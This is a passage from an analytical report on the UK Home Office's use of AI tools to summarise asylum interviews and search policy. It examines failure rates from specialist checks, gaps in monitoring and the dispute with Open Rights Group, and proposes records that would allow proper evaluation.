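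Calibre also checks the decision, not the summary. Assessors ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted with a claim. A caseworker could open every document and still get a false impression from the summary, and an assessor would notice this only by closely comparing the decision with the transcript.

### Checks on summaries in everyday use

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to Illingworth, who cites a freedom of information response, 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the same percentage from the campaign group's full report. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of these (15 per cent of the original 203) failed again.

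Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the specialists applied a different test. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In the later checks, a summary failed if a specialist thought it didn't help a caseworker understand the case, or scored it 2 or lower for factual consistency. Specialists separately scored whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for this could not make it fail.

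A summary that omitted the arrest on page 31 could therefore pass if it was otherwise useful and consistent. The later checks may have missed serious omissions that the pilot's specialists would have caught, and failed some accurate summaries for being unhelpful. Even if the tests had been identical and the specialists had picked the 203 summaries at random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for the 22 per cent figure and five for the 15 per cent figure.

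Open Rights Group says the specialists checked 0.3 per cent of summaries. The figure is based on an assumed total of about 70,000 cases over four months, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The tool started on 27 April, so about three months of cases is more realistic, which raises the share to nearly 0.4 per cent.

A random sample of 203 summaries gives about equally precise failure rates whether it comes from 10,000 summaries or 70,000, so the small share checked is not a good reason to doubt the rate. But because so few are checked, almost every faulty summary still reaches a caseworker, whereas specialists screened every summary in the pilot. The sample is also too small to show whether the tool fails more often for particular nationalities or interview languages. If it were split equally among ten languages, each would have about 20 summaries.

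Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If they had used only 10,000 summaries and 15 per cent were faulty, there would have been 1,500 to report. Caseworkers may be correcting the mistakes from the transcript without reporting them, or they may not be noticing them. The number of reports doesn't show which is happening, although only unnoticed mistakes would lead to wrong decisions.

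The Home Office checks the policy search tool even less. In April 2026, Alex Norris said that specialists were still testing it. Electronic Immigration Network reported that the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed by August that testing had stopped. This may be the more serious gap, because one outdated answer about a country can affect many claimants, while a faulty summary directly affects only one claim.

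Appeals may catch some AI mistakes, especially those that are visible in the refusal. A lawyer can search for a cited document and find that it doesn't exist, but an omission gives the lawyer no citation to check. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED. It is unclear whether either official tool was involved.

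### The dispute over the tools

The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It said it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The minister had earlier told Parliament that the Evaluation Taskforce, based in the Cabinet Office, had agreed the pilots' methods.

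This reply addresses the accusation that software decides asylum claims, but the main concern is that a caseworker who makes every decision personally can still rely on a summary that omits an important fact.

Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit and ask the borders inspector to investigate. It also commissioned a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). The opinion, which is not a court ruling, concluded that the department's approach is likely to be unlawful, partly because claimants may have no chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their words.

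The published evidence supports an audit more clearly than a suspension, because nobody has shown how often a faulty summary changes a decision. A less drastic step than suspension would be to bring back the pilot's check, in which a specialist read each summary before the caseworker did. That would use up some or all of the 23 minutes saved.

Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the system faster. It found that since April 2026 the monthly number of initial decisions has been about 42 per cent lower than a year earlier, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29 per cent. But the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, so caseworkers may have had fewer claims to decide, and these figures don't show that the tools slowed them down.

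Outsiders have had little success getting more information. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information law, ruled that the department could withhold material about the pilots' evaluation because it concerned the formulation of policy and someone had supplied it in confidence. The department has also refused to publish the prompt that tells the model how to summarise an interview. Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms, though the Home Office says it is completing its entries retrospectively.

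The borders inspector, Tuckett, has neither endorsed nor condemned the tools. He described their use as in its infancy and said the policy search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability. His inspection ended before the summary tool was fully rolled out. The inspectorate has since asked Open Rights Group for more information while it chooses its topics for 2027, but has not said whether it will investigate.

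### Records that would allow a proper test

The Home Office could learn much more from ordinary casework if it linked a few records for each claim:

| Record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt and date | Separating the effect of an update from a change in policy |
| The exact summary or policy answer shown | Finding omissions and tracing errors to a common source |
| The caseworker, and how the claim reached them | Measuring disparity among people with comparable cases |
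| Whether the caseworker opened the transcript or country note, and for how long | Distinguishing faster reading from skipped pages |
| The decision and any Calibre score | Comparing aided and unaided work |
| The result of any appeal or reconsideration, with reasons | Finding groups of reversals with the same cause |

The minister told Parliament that the department logs all questions put to the policy search tool and can audit them. Calibre's routine checks covered about 3,000 decisions in a year. If half had come from caseworkers with a tool and half from similar caseworkers without it, the margin of error for a difference in the rate of satisfactory scores would have been about 3.5 percentage points, far smaller than in the pilots.

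Appeal results are harder to link. After the Home Office moved to a new casework system, Atlas, it could no longer send appeal results back to the units that made the decisions, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. The department records some reasons for conceding appeals. A team that reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a judge withdrew some of them in 2024, and in 74 per cent of those withdrawals the original decision was wrong or partly flawed. If the record also included the AI summary, reviewers could check whether the flaw came from it.

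A simple before-and-after comparison would be unreliable even with complete records. In July 2025, when policy search reached every unit, managers also raised productivity targets. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42 per cent, typically after about 11 months in the job. A change in decisions could therefore reflect the new targets or a less experienced workforce. Randomly choosing which caseworkers get a tool first would avoid much of this problem.

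OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. If this includes the version the Home Office uses, both tools will need a new model. This would give the department another chance to test them. It could compare the old and new models on closed interviews and stagger the switch at random.
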